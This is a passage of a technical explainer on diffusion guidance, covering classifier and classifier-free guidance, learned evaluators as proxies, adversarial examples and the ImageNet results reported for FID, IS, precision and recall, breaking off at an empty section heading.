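# What diffusion guidance shows about optimizing against learned evaluators

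## Diffusion models, learned evaluators and adversarial examples

Diffusion guidance is a family of techniques for steering a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into an image over many small steps. At each step, guidance pushes the image towards a better match with a class label or caption, or towards a higher rating from a second network. A number called the guidance scale sets the strength of the push.

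The guidance scale is a single number, which makes guidance useful for studying a more general problem. People rarely have a formula for what they want from an image, so they train a network to approximate it and then optimize against the network's score. This sometimes improves the images and sometimes only raises the score.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the recipe that much later work builds on. It begins by destroying images. Take a photograph x₀ and add a little Gaussian noise, then a little more, for 1,000 steps. Nobody has to carry out the steps one at a time, because Gaussian noise added to Gaussian noise is still Gaussian. The noisy image at step t is

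xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

where ε is a draw of standard Gaussian noise. If step t adds noise of variance βₜ, then αₜ = 1 − βₜ, and ᾱₜ is the product of all the α's up to t. Ho and colleagues let βₜ climb from 0.0001 to 0.02. With those values the photograph enters the last noisy image with a weight of about 0.006, so what remains is noise for all practical purposes.

Training uses this formula to mix a photograph with some noise ε at a random step t, which gives xₜ. The network takes xₜ and t and outputs an estimate ε̂(xₜ, t) of the noise. The loss is the squared difference between ε̂ and ε, so the network is trained only to distinguish noise from picture, and no part of the procedure measures whether an image is good.

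Sampling runs the other way. It starts from pure noise and repeats

xₜ₋₁ = (1/√αₜ) · [xₜ − ((1 − αₜ)/√(1 − ᾱₜ)) · ε̂(xₜ, t)] + σₜz

down to t = 1. In words: subtract a small portion of the predicted noise, rescale, and add a little fresh noise σₜz (the last step leaves this out).

Guidance depends on a second reading of the same network. The score of a distribution is the gradient of its log-density. For noisy images, it is the direction in pixel space in which xₜ would become more probable fastest. Suppose for a moment that the original x₀ were known. Then xₜ is Gaussian around √ᾱₜ · x₀, and the gradient of its log-density is −(xₜ − √ᾱₜ · x₀)/(1 − ᾱₜ), which equals −ε/√(1 − ᾱₜ). During sampling x₀ is unknown, and many originals could have led to the same xₜ. The score of the whole noisy distribution is the average of these gradients over the possible originals, weighted by how probable each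 one is given xₜ. A network that minimizes squared error also outputs an average, namely the mean of the noise given xₜ. The two averages match, so

∇ log p(xₜ) ≈ −ε̂(xₜ, t)/√(1 − ᾱₜ).

*In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) writes the score in an equivalent form that is easier to picture, as the predicted clean image minus the noisy image, divided by the noise variance. The score therefore points from the noisy image towards the network's best guess at the clean one. It is only an estimate, and Ho and Salimans (2022) point out in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* that the output of an unconstrained network need not be the gradient of any function.

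Scores add because the logarithm of a product is a sum. To sample from p(x) multiplied by another factor, one can therefore add the gradient of that factor's logarithm to the score at every step. The factor can be any network that is differentiable in the pixels. A generator can also take a class label or caption c as an extra input, and it then estimates the score of p(xₜ|c) instead of p(xₜ).

Some generators use flow matching, where the network predicts a velocity between noise and image instead of the noise. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) treats velocity and score as equivalent parameterizations, so the same additions also work with flow matching.

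### Learned evaluators are proxies

A learned evaluator is a trained network whose output is used as a proxy for what people want. "Rating" is a clearer word for that output than "score", which means a gradient in work on diffusion models.

The simplest learned evaluator is an image classifier, which takes an image x and returns a probability p(y|x) for each label y. It is usually trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes with roughly 1,300 photographs each. CLIP rates how well an image matches a text. *Are metrics measuring what they should?* (2022) describes it as having one encoder for images and one for descriptions, trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet to give matching pairs similar vectors and mismatched pairs dissimilar ones. A preference reward model such as ImageReward comes closer to measuring what people want, because it learns from their choices between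 generated images and returns one number for how much they would like a new one.

None of these networks measures what people want. A classifier is trained to give the right label on real photographs, and it can use any pattern that goes with the label there. It can use the shape of a dog, but it may also use the lawn behind the dog or a faint texture that no person would notice. The training data also contain no correct answer for an image that no camera would ever produce. A rating is therefore a proxy that tracks human judgment on images like the ones in the training set but is not guaranteed to do so on others. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) compared such a classifier to a "Potemkin village" because it works well on natural data but fails on inputs that are unlikely to occur naturally.

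Whether this matters depends on how people use the evaluator. If they use it to rate a thousand images that were made without reference to it, some ratings will be too high and some too low, but the average may be quite informative. If a sampler searches for images with high ratings, it finds some that deserve them and others that the evaluator rates too highly, and these errors matter more the harder it searches.

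### How tiny changes add up

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a network's output changes, even though people see no corresponding change in the input. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that even a linear model can have adversarial examples.

Suppose a linear classifier takes a grayscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with values between 0 and 1, multiplies each pixel by a weight, and adds up the results. The sum is the log-odds that the image shows a cat. Every weight is +0.05 or −0.05, and the sum for some image is −2, which is a probability of 12%. If we raise each pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lower each pixel with a negative weight by 0.01, and all the values stay between 0 and 1, each change adds only 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 to the sum. But the 10,000 changes together add 5, which raises the log-odds from −2 to 3 and the probability from 12% to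 95%. The picture looks the same to a person, because a shift of 0.01 is less than three gray levels out of 255.

Random changes of the same size have almost no effect. If a coin flip decides whether each pixel goes up or down, the expected change in the sum is zero and the typical change is 0.05, a hundredth of the change produced by the coordinated attack. The probability stays within about one percentage point of its original value. In general, a coordinated change of ε per pixel shifts the sum by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels, so larger images are easier to attack if the average weight size stays the same.

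Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a real linear classifier that separated handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean digits to 99% after a coordinated change of 0.25 per pixel. That change is large enough to see, but people can still read the digits easily, and the pattern of changes looks nothing like the difference between a 3 and a 7. Deep networks were also vulnerable. On the full set of digits, the same kind of attack made one network misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. Training that network on digits with random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving an error rate of 86.2%. Adversarial training, which uses the adversarial examples as training data, helped a good deal more.

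The linear explanation is probably incomplete for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are more non-linear along the attack direction than along random directions. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that linear classifiers are not always vulnerable to adversarial examples, and reviews a rival account in which adversarial changes carry real but fragile features of the target class. This dispute has limited bearing on guidance, because all sides accept that adversarial changes exist and that an evaluator's gradient can be used to find them with little computation.

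Suppose a linear evaluator has weights w, and the quantity people care about is also linear, with weights v. A step of length δ along w raises the rating by δ‖w‖ and the real quantity by δ‖v‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and v. If w and v are nearly perpendicular, the rating rises while the real quantity barely changes. The evaluator can still agree with the real quantity on almost every photograph, provided photographs vary little in the directions where w and v differ. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) makes a matching point about classifiers, that a large angle to the true rule is enough for adversarial examples to exist.

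Classifier guidance computes the gradient of log p(y|x) with respect to the pixels and moves the image along it. The standard adversarial attack computes the same gradient, but in guidance the generator's score also pulls the image back towards plausible pictures at every step, and the classifier has usually been trained on noisy images. How much protection these differences give is an empirical question. Noise training failed on the digits, which is a reason not to assume the protection is adequate, though diffusion noise covers a far wider range of strengths.

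### The metrics are learned evaluators too

Most of the evidence about guidance comes as one of five numbers.

*Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) introduced the Inception Score (IS). It runs each generated image through Inception, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and computes exp(E[KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y))]), which is high when each image gets one confident label and the labels vary across images. Salimans and colleagues proposed it as a substitute for paid annotators, whose judgments had varied with the set-up. Annotators who got feedback on their mistakes became better at spotting flaws and judged the images more harshly.

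The Inception Score never looks at real images. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, proposed the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) to fix that. It fits one Gaussian to Inception's internal features of real images (mean μ, covariance Σ) and another to the features of generated ones (m and S), and measures the distance between them:

FID = ‖μ − m‖² + Tr(Σ + S − 2(ΣS)^½).

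Lower is better. In Heusel and colleagues' tests FID rose steadily as they added more noise, blur or black rectangles to images.

Precision and recall measure separately what FID combines into one number. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, represent images by features from VGG-16, another classifier, and draw a sphere around each image that reaches its third-nearest neighbor. Precision is the share of generated images that land inside the spheres of real ones, and recall is the share of real images that land inside the spheres of generated ones. Roughly, precision measures realism and recall measures variety. Having both is useful because FID can be similar for very different generators. Among four versions of a face generator, FID was nearly equal for one that made high-quality faces with less variety and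 one whose faces were almost all broken.

The CLIP score rates how well an image fits a text. *CLIPScore* (2021) introduced it for judging captions and defined it as 2.5 × max(cos(image vector, text vector), 0). Researchers now also use it on generated images.

Each of these metrics uses a trained network, so each is a learned evaluator, just like a classifier that steers the sampler. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, used the first four and wrote that they match human judgment well but are "not a perfect proxy". Ho and Salimans noted that if guidance amounts to a mild attack on an image classifier, FID and IS might improve simply because they too rely on image classifiers.

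Researchers also optimize against these metrics by hand, without gradients. Ho and colleagues chose their simple training loss over the theoretically cleaner one because it gave better samples. The simple loss lowered FID on a set of small images from 13.51 to 3.17 but slightly worsened the model's likelihood on the data.

### Guidance scales, and two evaluators that disagree

Classifier guidance multiplies the classifier's gradient by a factor s, so the sampler follows ∇ log p(xₜ) + s · ∇ log p(y|xₜ). When s = 0, there is no guidance. Since s · log p(y|x) is the logarithm of p(y|x)^s, the sampler's target is, at least approximately, the tilted distribution p(x) · p(y|x)^s, which is the generator's distribution reweighted by the classifier's rating.

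Classifier-free guidance (CFG) uses no classifier. It runs the generator with the condition c and without it, and extrapolates:

ε̂(xₜ) + γ · [ε̂(xₜ, c) − ε̂(xₜ)].

At γ = 0 the condition has no effect, at γ = 1 sampling is conditional but unguided, and larger values strengthen the condition's effect further. Maleki and Pourmoazemi (2025) use this convention in *Diffusion Models*, but write λ instead of γ. Ho and Salimans write the same expression as (1 + w) · ε̂(xₜ, c) − w · ε̂(xₜ), so γ = 1 + w. Their unguided setting is therefore w = 0, and w = 3 corresponds to γ = 4.

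*What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) reports that raising the CFG scale γ in Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open text-to-image model, improves the average ImageReward rating but steadily worsens FID against COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs. The effect is hard to interpret because both metrics are learned evaluators and they move in opposite directions.

Lee and Kim describe this as a rise in quality that FID fails to measure. But they define an image's quality as its rating from a scoring function such as ImageReward, so that description is only as reliable as the reward model. Their case against FID is stronger. They analyzed how FID changes with the number of sampling steps, a setting that produces the same disagreement. Two thirds of the rise in FID lay along a single direction in Inception's features, which runs from cluttered scenes to pictures of one simple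 subject. Pictures of a single subject are less typical of COCO, but that hardly makes them worse.

So we can't tell from either number whether the more strongly guided images are better. When does a higher rating mean a better image, and when has the sampler only found something that the evaluator alone responds to?

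## Classifier guidance and the gradient of a separate classifier

In 2021 the best image generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs), and users could trade some of a GAN's variety for more convincing individual images. Diffusion models had no comparable control. Dhariwal and Nichol, then at OpenAI, suspected that this explained part of the gap in image quality. They turned to classifier guidance, which uses the gradient of a separately trained classifier to steer every sampling step. Earlier researchers had applied it to diffusion models on the small images of CIFAR-10. Dhariwal and Nichol applied it on ImageNet and measured how the results changed as they increased the guidance strength.

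### From Bayes' rule to a shifted mean

An ordinary sampling step draws a slightly cleaner image xₜ₋₁ from a Gaussian p(xₜ₋₁|xₜ), whose mean μ and covariance Σ come from the generator. Guidance needs the same step for images of class y only. Bayes' rule gives

p(xₜ₋₁|xₜ, y) = p(xₜ₋₁|xₜ) · p(y|xₜ₋₁, xₜ) / p(y|xₜ).

The denominator does not depend on xₜ₋₁, so it only rescales the result. The numerator also simplifies. The noisier image xₜ is just xₜ₋₁ with more noise, and the noise has nothing to do with the label, so xₜ adds no information about y beyond what xₜ₋₁ already holds. That leaves

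p(xₜ₋₁|xₜ, y) ∝ p(xₜ₋₁|xₜ) · p(y|xₜ₋₁).

The noise is independent of the label by construction, because it comes from a random number generator that never receives the label. Zhao and Schwing (2025), in *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, question this independence. On one-dimensional data, they found that a generator trained with labels and a guided generator trained without them follow different paths from noise to sample. Errors in the trained networks are a more likely cause of the difference, especially since the paths changed a lot when Zhao and Schwing swapped one classifier for another.

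The first factor is a Gaussian and the second is a neural network, so there is no exact way to sample from their product. Dhariwal and Nichol therefore replace the logarithm of the second factor with a straight-line approximation around μ (a first-order Taylor expansion):

log p(y|x) ≈ log p(y|μ) + (x − μ)ᵀg, where g is the gradient of log p(y|x) at x = μ.

Adding this to the logarithm of the Gaussian and completing the square gives

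−½(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) + (x − μ)ᵀg = −½(x − μ − Σg)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ − Σg) + ½gᵀΣg.

The last term is a constant. The rest is the logarithm of another Gaussian with the same covariance, whose mean has moved from μ to μ + Σg. With a guidance scale s it moves to μ + sΣg, and the whole algorithm is:

1. Start from pure noise.
2. Run the generator on xₜ to get μ and Σ.
3. Run the classifier on xₜ and compute the gradient g of log p(y|xₜ) with respect to the pixels.
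4. Draw xₜ₋₁ from a Gaussian with mean μ + sΣg and covariance Σ, and repeat from step 2 until no noise is left.

Step 3 takes the gradient at the current image instead of at μ, which is a further small approximation.

The straight-line approximation is good when each step is small, because the Gaussian then covers a region too narrow for the classifier's output to bend much. A large s can move the mean outside that region, where the approximation is no longer justified. Suppose the noise in one pixel has a standard deviation of 0.1, so its variance is 0.01, and the gradient there is 3. At s = 1 the mean moves by 0.01 × 3 = 0.03, well within one standard deviation. At s = 10 it moves by 0.3, or three standard deviations.

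The derivation also fails for deterministic samplers such as DDIM, which add no fresh noise and need far fewer steps. With Σ = 0 the shift would vanish. For these samplers Dhariwal and Nichol go through the score. The generator's score is −ε̂(xₜ)/√(1 − ᾱₜ), so adding s · ∇ log p(y|xₜ) to it amounts to replacing the predicted noise with

ε̃ = ε̂(xₜ) − s · √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ∇ log p(y|xₜ).

As usual, the sampler then computes the clean image that ε̃ implies, (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̃)/√ᾱₜ, and mixes it with ε̃ in the proportions for the next, lower noise level.

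### Training on noisy images, and the role of the scale

The formula requires p(y|xₜ), the probability of the label given a *noisy* image. Early in sampling, xₜ is almost pure noise, and the correct probability is close to 1 in 1,000 for every class. A classifier trained only on clean photographs has not learned to predict this. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) found that such classifiers lose accuracy on noisy images and that their gradients become unstable, which makes them useless for guidance without some repair. Dhariwal and Nichol avoided the problem by training their classifier on images with the same noise used to train the generator. For images of 256 by 256 pixels, the classifier had 54 million parameters to the generator's 554 million, and training it took about a twentieth of the computation.

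In the tilted distribution p(x) · p(y|x)^s, the scale s is an exponent on the classifier's probability. If the generator is equally likely to produce two images, and the classifier gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 for "corgi", guidance makes the first 1.8 times as likely as the second at s = 1 and 1.8¹⁰, or about 357, times as likely at s = 10. For images rated 0.99 and 0.9, the ratio at s = 10 is only about 2.6. A large scale therefore removes images that the classifier scores well below 1 and does much less to choose among those it scores near 1. Some of the removed images will be bad pictures, but others will be good pictures of a corgi in an odd pose or half hidden by a sofa.

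The generator can also take the label as an input. Without guidance, it then samples from p(x|y), which is proportional to p(x) · p(y|x), and guidance at scale s changes the target distribution to one proportional to p(x) · p(y|x)^(1+s). The same s therefore produces a stronger total preference for the label in a conditional generator than in an unconditional one.

### The ImageNet results

Dhariwal and Nichol tested both kinds of generator on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. One of their metrics was sFID, a variant of FID computed from Inception features that preserve position in the image. Lower scores are better, as with FID.

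| Generator | Guidance | FID | sFID | IS | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | none | 26.21 | 6.35 | 39.70 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Unconditional | s = 1 | 33.03 | 6.99 | 32.92 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Unconditional | s = 10 | 12.00 | 10.40 | 95.41 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Conditional | none | 10.94 | 6.02 | 100.98 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | s = 1 | 4.59 | 5.25 | 186.70 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
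| Conditional | s = 10 | 9.11 | 10.93 | 283.92 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

For the conditional generator, each increase in s makes the images more recognizable but less varied. Precision and the Inception Score rise, and recall falls. FID improves with both recognizability and variety, so it is best at an intermediate s. It falls from 10.94 to 4.59 at s = 1, then rises to 9.11 at s = 10, where recall is about half its original value. A finer sweep on 128-pixel images showed the same smooth tradeoff.

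Strong guidance (s = 10) improved the unconditional generator's FID from 26.21 to 12.00, close to that of a conditional generator without guidance. But its sFID worsened from 6.35 to 10.40, even though both metrics compare generated images with real ones through the same network. The cause might be a loss of variety, if the guided images share a few standard layouts, or it might be artifacts, and the table isn't enough to tell which.

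The conditional generator at s = 10 has an Inception Score of 284, shown at the bottom of the IS column. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) reports a score of about 233 for real ImageNet photographs at this size. The generated images can score higher than real photographs only if the metric rewards unmistakable examples of a class, since real photographs often aren't unmistakable.

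A sampler that produces less varied images might also be copying its training data. Dhariwal and Nichol compared a handful of guided samples with the closest training photographs and found no copies, but those samples used guidance scales of 1 and 2.5, well below 10.

In 2021 an FID of 4.59 was better than the best GAN's, and adding a second generator to enlarge smaller images lowered it to 3.94. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, and the second row of the table shows the more lasting result.

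### The failure at a scale of 1

In theory, s = 1 is the correct setting for an unconditional generator because it makes the target exactly p(x|y), but in practice it made almost every metric worse. FID rose from 26.21 to 33.03 and the Inception Score fell. Dhariwal and Nichol report that the classifier gave the final images a probability of around 50% for the intended class, but the images did not look like that class. When they raised the scale, the probability rose to nearly 100% and the images did match. For example, their samples for "Pembroke Welsh corgi" are unconvincing at s = 1 and clearly corgis at s = 10.

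With 1,000 classes, 50% is a high rating. If it had been accurate, about half of the images should have passed as corgis. So the sampler had followed the classifier's gradient to images that the classifier rated far too highly, and in that sense the *weaker* guidance fooled it. One would expect the opposite if optimization pressure were the only cause of such errors. Guidance that only exploited the classifier's errors would also have produced a 50% rating without a corgi, but making it ten times stronger should then have produced a higher rating and still no corgi.

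A higher guidance scale may have helped because guidance at s = 1 was too weak to determine what the picture showed. Zhao and Schwing argue that guidance works by driving samples away from the classifier's decision boundary, where classes overlap, and that a low scale doesn't push hard enough to do this. In one of their one-dimensional tests at a scale of 1, many samples meant for one class ended up in the other. *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models* (2022) reports that guidance gradients are often very small and vary from step to step, so they need a very large multiplier.

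This suggests a plausible explanation, though nobody has confirmed it for the corgis. The broad composition of an image forms early in sampling. If classifier guidance is weak at that stage, a different image forms, and in later steps the gradient can only adjust details, which raises the rating without producing a dog. Strong guidance determines the composition before it is fixed.

The gradient may have been wrong as well as weak. Exact guidance at s = 1, averaged over all the classes in their natural proportions, would reproduce the generator's original distribution and leave FID near 26. FID instead rose to 33, so the classifier's gradient, or the approximations used with it, made the samples worse.

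*Denoising Likelihood Score Matching for Conditional Score-based Data Generation* (Chao, Sun and colleagues, 2022) traces such errors to the loss used to train classifiers. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, measures only how accurate the probabilities are, but guidance uses only their gradient. On a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, the classifier's probabilities improved during training while the error in its gradient grew.

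A classifier's probabilities can be accurate even when their slopes are inaccurate. Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026) show this in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* by multiplying the true probability by 1 + δ · sin(nx₁), which adds a fast ripple along one coordinate. With n = 1,000 and δ = 1/√n, the probability is never off by more than about 3%, but the slope of its logarithm is off by up to nδ, or about 32. In their 50-dimensional simulation, raising n from 10 to 1,000 cut the classifier's average KL divergence from the true probabilities about tenfold but increased the mean squared error of its gradient from about 4 to about 300. The ripple resembles an adversarial example in that a tiny change in the input has a disproportionately large effect on the output.

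Sahu and colleagues also prove that a small classification error does guarantee a small gradient error if the classifier is about as smooth as the true probabilities. They concede that typical deep networks may not meet their conditions, but they found some support in an experiment on handwritten digits. They trained two classifiers with nearly equal accuracy (86.7% and 86.1%), one built from smoother functions. The smoother one guided better, according to a third classifier not used for guidance.

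### Pushing harder compared with a better gradient

Scaling up a partly wrong gradient is a crude fix. On CIFAR-10, Chao and colleagues compared it with a direct fix, training a classifier with an extra loss term so that its gradient plus the generator's score would point from each noisy image towards the original. They tested three samplers: an ordinary classifier without scaling, the same classifier with scaled-up gradients, and the corrected classifier without scaling.

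| Measure | Ordinary | Scaled up | Corrected gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 4.10 | 12.48 | 2.25 |
| IS | 9.08 | 9.37 | 9.90 |
| Precision within each class | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Recall within each class | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Classification accuracy score | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.58 |

The last row is the most useful for the corgi problem. It measures how well a new classifier recognizes real photographs after training only on the generated ones. Images that don't match their labels make the new classifier less accurate, however highly the guiding classifier rated them. Scaling up raised the score from 0.38 to 0.46, so the extra pressure put more real class information into the images. Correcting the gradient raised it to 0.58 and kept the variety, though scaling up still gave higher precision within each class.

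Some researchers hold that adversarial changes carry real but fragile features of a class. If so, a new classifier could learn from patterns that no person can see. Although the score is independent of the guiding classifier, it still depends on tendencies that image classifiers share. CIFAR-10 images are also only 32 pixels wide, so results on them may not carry over to ImageNet.

### The claim about adversarial examples

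Dhariwal and Nichol write that they could raise the scale "by an order of magnitude without obtaining adversarial examples". Their evidence is that when they raised it from s = 1 to s = 10, the images remained recognizable, and those from the unconditional generator became much more recognizable. This result was not obvious in advance, because adversarial attacks follow the same kind of gradient.

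However, the paper reports no test designed to detect adversarial examples. The classifier that rated the images at nearly 100% is the one whose gradient the sampler followed, so its rating is no evidence that the images aren't adversarial. The images were otherwise evaluated only by the authors' inspection and by metrics based on Inception, which might share the guiding classifier's weaknesses. It would have helped to use a separate classifier, as in the digit experiment, or to have people name the object in each image without knowing the intended class.

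It is also unclear what would have counted as an adversarial example here, because the usual definition compares an altered input with the original, and a guided sample has no original. A recognizable corgi can still contain a faint texture that raises the classifier's rating from 90% to 99.9%. Visual inspection would miss that texture, though for many purposes it would be harmless. The claim is therefore best read as meaning that strong guidance did not produce images that the classifier accepts but people reject. The evidence for that narrower claim is fairly good, although weaker guidance, at s = 1, did produce such images.

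Raising the guidance scale by an order of magnitude also adds less pressure than the number suggests. The scale has no fixed unit. In Dhariwal and Nichol's searches, the preferred value for conditional generators ran from 0.5 on 128-pixel images to 9 on 512-pixel images with a 25-step deterministic sampler. The classifier's gradient also shrinks as its confidence grows. With two classes, the gradient of log p equals (1 − p) times the gradient of the log-odds, so guidance at scale s multiplies the log-odds gradient by s(1 − p). This multiplier is 0.5 when p = 0.5 and s = 1, but only 0.1 when p = 0.99 and s = 10. That fits Dhariwal and Nichol's observation that raising the scale from 0 to 5.5 with the starting noise fixed changed some images drastically and others hardly at all. Because a probability can't go above 1, a classifier-guided sampler has a protection it would lack with an evaluator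 that had no upper limit.

### The truncation trick in GANs

GANs already had a comparable control. A GAN turns a vector z of random numbers into an image in one pass. In training, the entries of z come from a standard Gaussian. Brock and colleagues found that they could improve individual images by redrawing any entry whose size exceeded a threshold, a method they called the truncation trick. A threshold of 2 changes little, but at 0.04 every entry is close to zero and the images of a class are nearly identical.

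BigGAN-deep, a deeper version of BigGAN, behaved much like the guided diffusion model. On 256-pixel images, it had an FID of 6.9 and an Inception Score of 171 without truncation. FID rose to 8.1 at the truncation that matched the Inception Score of real photographs, and to 27 at the truncation that gave the highest Inception Score, 317.

Truncation uses no classifier or gradient, so it can't be an attack on a classifier. Yet it pushes the Inception Score far above that of real photographs while variety collapses. Any method that concentrates on the most typical images of a class can be expected to give this pattern. A rising Inception Score with falling recall is therefore not enough to show whether guidance has fooled a classifier.

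Guidance mostly offered a better trade-off than truncation. Dhariwal and Nichol found that it gave a better FID at every Inception Score. Its trade-off between precision and recall was better only up to a certain level of precision, which BigGAN-deep could exceed and guidance could not. At the settings they compared for 256-pixel images, BigGAN-deep had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.28, against 0.82 and 0.52 for guidance. The difference in recall was visible in the samples. The diffusion model produced images of single flamingos, and of tench (a freshwater fish) without a person holding them, which were missing from the GAN samples.

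Truncation also made many of the large GANs produce saturated, broken images, because they had not been trained on truncated inputs. Only 16% of Brock and colleagues' models worked with truncation at first. Adding a training penalty that made the generator smoother raised the share to 60%.

Diffusion models have an apparent equivalent that needs no classifier, which is to lower the "temperature" by either shrinking the noise in each sampling step or scaling up the generator's own score. Dhariwal and Nichol tried both and got smooth, blurry images with low precision and low recall. The gain from guidance therefore depended on what the classifier had learned about the classes, and did not come from favoring the images to which the generator assigns the highest probability.

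### What replaced it

Few image generators use a separate classifier today. The method needs an extra network trained at every noise level and labeled data with a fixed list of classes, which suits ImageNet but not free-form text prompts. The formula is still used where an evaluator is available in another form. *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* (2026) steers a diffusion model towards strings that satisfy a formal language, and computes the probability that the output will satisfy it analytically instead of training a classifier.

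Zhao and Schwing describe classifier-free guidance as the de facto standard for images. Ho and Salimans kept the idea of following the gradient of log p(y|x) but obtained that gradient from the generator itself.

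## Classifier-free guidance and the generator's own implicit classifier

Ho and Salimans developed classifier-free guidance (CFG) partly because they worried that classifier guidance might improve FID and the Inception Score (IS) only by fooling image classifiers, on which both metrics depend. They also suspected that guided diffusion models were starting to resemble GANs, which already did well on these metrics. CFG uses no classifier gradient, so if it produced the same gains, the gradient could not be essential to them.

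### One network, with and without labels

One network can make both predictions that CFG needs, ε̂(xₜ, c) with the label and ε̂(xₜ) without it. During training, the program replaces the label with a "null" label in a random fraction of cases. Ho and Salimans tried fractions of 10%, 20% and 50%. The first two worked about equally well and 50% was worse, so only a small fraction of the training cases need to be unlabeled.

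The sampling rule follows from Bayes' rule. The probability of a label given a noisy image is p(c|xₜ) = p(xₜ|c) · p(c)/p(xₜ). Since p(c) does not depend on the image, taking the logarithm and then the gradient gives

∇ log p(c|xₜ) = ∇ log p(xₜ|c) − ∇ log p(xₜ).

A generator that estimates both scores on the right therefore contains an implicit classifier, proportional to p(xₜ|c)/p(xₜ), that nobody trained as a classifier. In terms of predicted noise, its gradient is −[ε̂(xₜ, c) − ε̂(xₜ)]/√(1 − ᾱₜ). Putting this into the formula for classifier guidance, with w as the scale and a conditional generator as the starting point, gives

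ε̃ = ε̂(xₜ, c) + w · [ε̂(xₜ, c) − ε̂(xₜ)] = (1 + w) · ε̂(xₜ, c) − w · ε̂(xₜ).

The difference in brackets is what the label adds to the prediction. If the label is "malamute", both predictions favor sharp edges and plausible lighting, so these largely cancel. The sampler exaggerates the remaining features, which make a picture more like a malamute than like ImageNet images in general. Ramanan and Rajagopalan (2026), in *Probability-Flow Distillation*, write the intended target as p(x|c) multiplied by the ratio p(x|c)/p(x) raised to the power γ − 1, though the sampler does not draw exactly from that distribution.

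It was not obvious that guidance with the generator's implicit classifier would work. Ho and Salimans cite earlier research in which classifiers derived from generative models usually did worse than classifiers trained directly, even when the generative model had exactly the right form. A real generator doesn't have exactly the right form, so there is no guarantee that the classifier derived from it will perform well.

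### The ImageNet sweep

Ho and Salimans tested the rule on ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels, with 256 sampling steps and 50,000 samples for each value of w.

| w | γ | FID | IS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 4.53 | 106 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.98 | 208 |
| 1 | 2 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 2 | 3 | 15.93 | 377 |
| 3 | 4 | 19.77 | 407 |
| 4 | 5 | 21.53 | 421 |

A little guidance improves both metrics. From w = 0.3 to w = 4, IS keeps rising, but FID becomes almost nine times worse. (Ho and Salimans describe FID as "monotonically decreasing" over this range, but the table shows it rising, so they presumably mean that quality as measured by FID decreases.) At w = 1, the images have about the same FID as images made without guidance, but 3.6 times the IS. Both metrics use the same Inception network, but only FID compares the samples with real photographs.

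The samples at w = 3 also had saturated colors. One cause may be that guidance extrapolates the sampler's estimate of the clean image along with the predicted noise, since the estimate is linear in that noise. If a pixel's redness is 0.8 with the label and 0.6 without it, then w = 3 gives 0.8 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.4, which is above the maximum of 1.

The best scale depends on the data and the generator. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports that γ = 1.5 improved the FID of DiT-XL/2, a later generator, from 9.62 to 2.27 on 256-pixel ImageNet. Zhao and Schwing found that guidance worsened FID on the small images of CIFAR-10, from 1.85 without guidance to 5.10 at γ = 1.75 and 16.34 at γ = 4. They infer that the ten classes of CIFAR-10 overlap little, which would leave guidance little to correct.

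CFG runs the generator twice per step, so it is fair to compare CFG at 128 steps with a classifier-guided sampler at about 256. At 128 steps, CFG's best FID was 3.02, compared with 2.97 for Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier guidance. Researchers adopted CFG because it was simpler and worked about as well.

### Did classifier guidance fool the metrics?

The sweep by Ho and Salimans shows that a purely generative method can improve both IS and FID, without the gradient of any separately trained classifier. Truncation had already raised the IS of BigGAN-deep to 253 on 128-pixel images, but FID at that level of truncation was much worse (25, compared with 5.7 at the setting usually reported).

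The sweep shows that good FID and IS are not evidence of an attack on the classifier, because a method without classifier gradients gets them too. Classifier guidance may still be exploiting the classifier's errors, since two methods can reach similar scores in different ways.

Dhariwal and Nichol's failure at s = 1 is more direct evidence. The sampler had fooled the guiding classifier, but IS and FID both got worse, so the classifier's errors did not carry over to the metrics. This is one case at a low scale, so it does not show whether the same holds at high scales.

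CFG raises IS almost by construction. IS rewards confident labels from Inception, CFG pushes images towards confident labels from the generator's implicit classifier, and the two networks learned from the same labels. A higher IS therefore confirms that the push worked, but it doesn't mean the images are better. A picture can become more recognizable as a malamute while its colors get worse.

### Non-conservative vector fields

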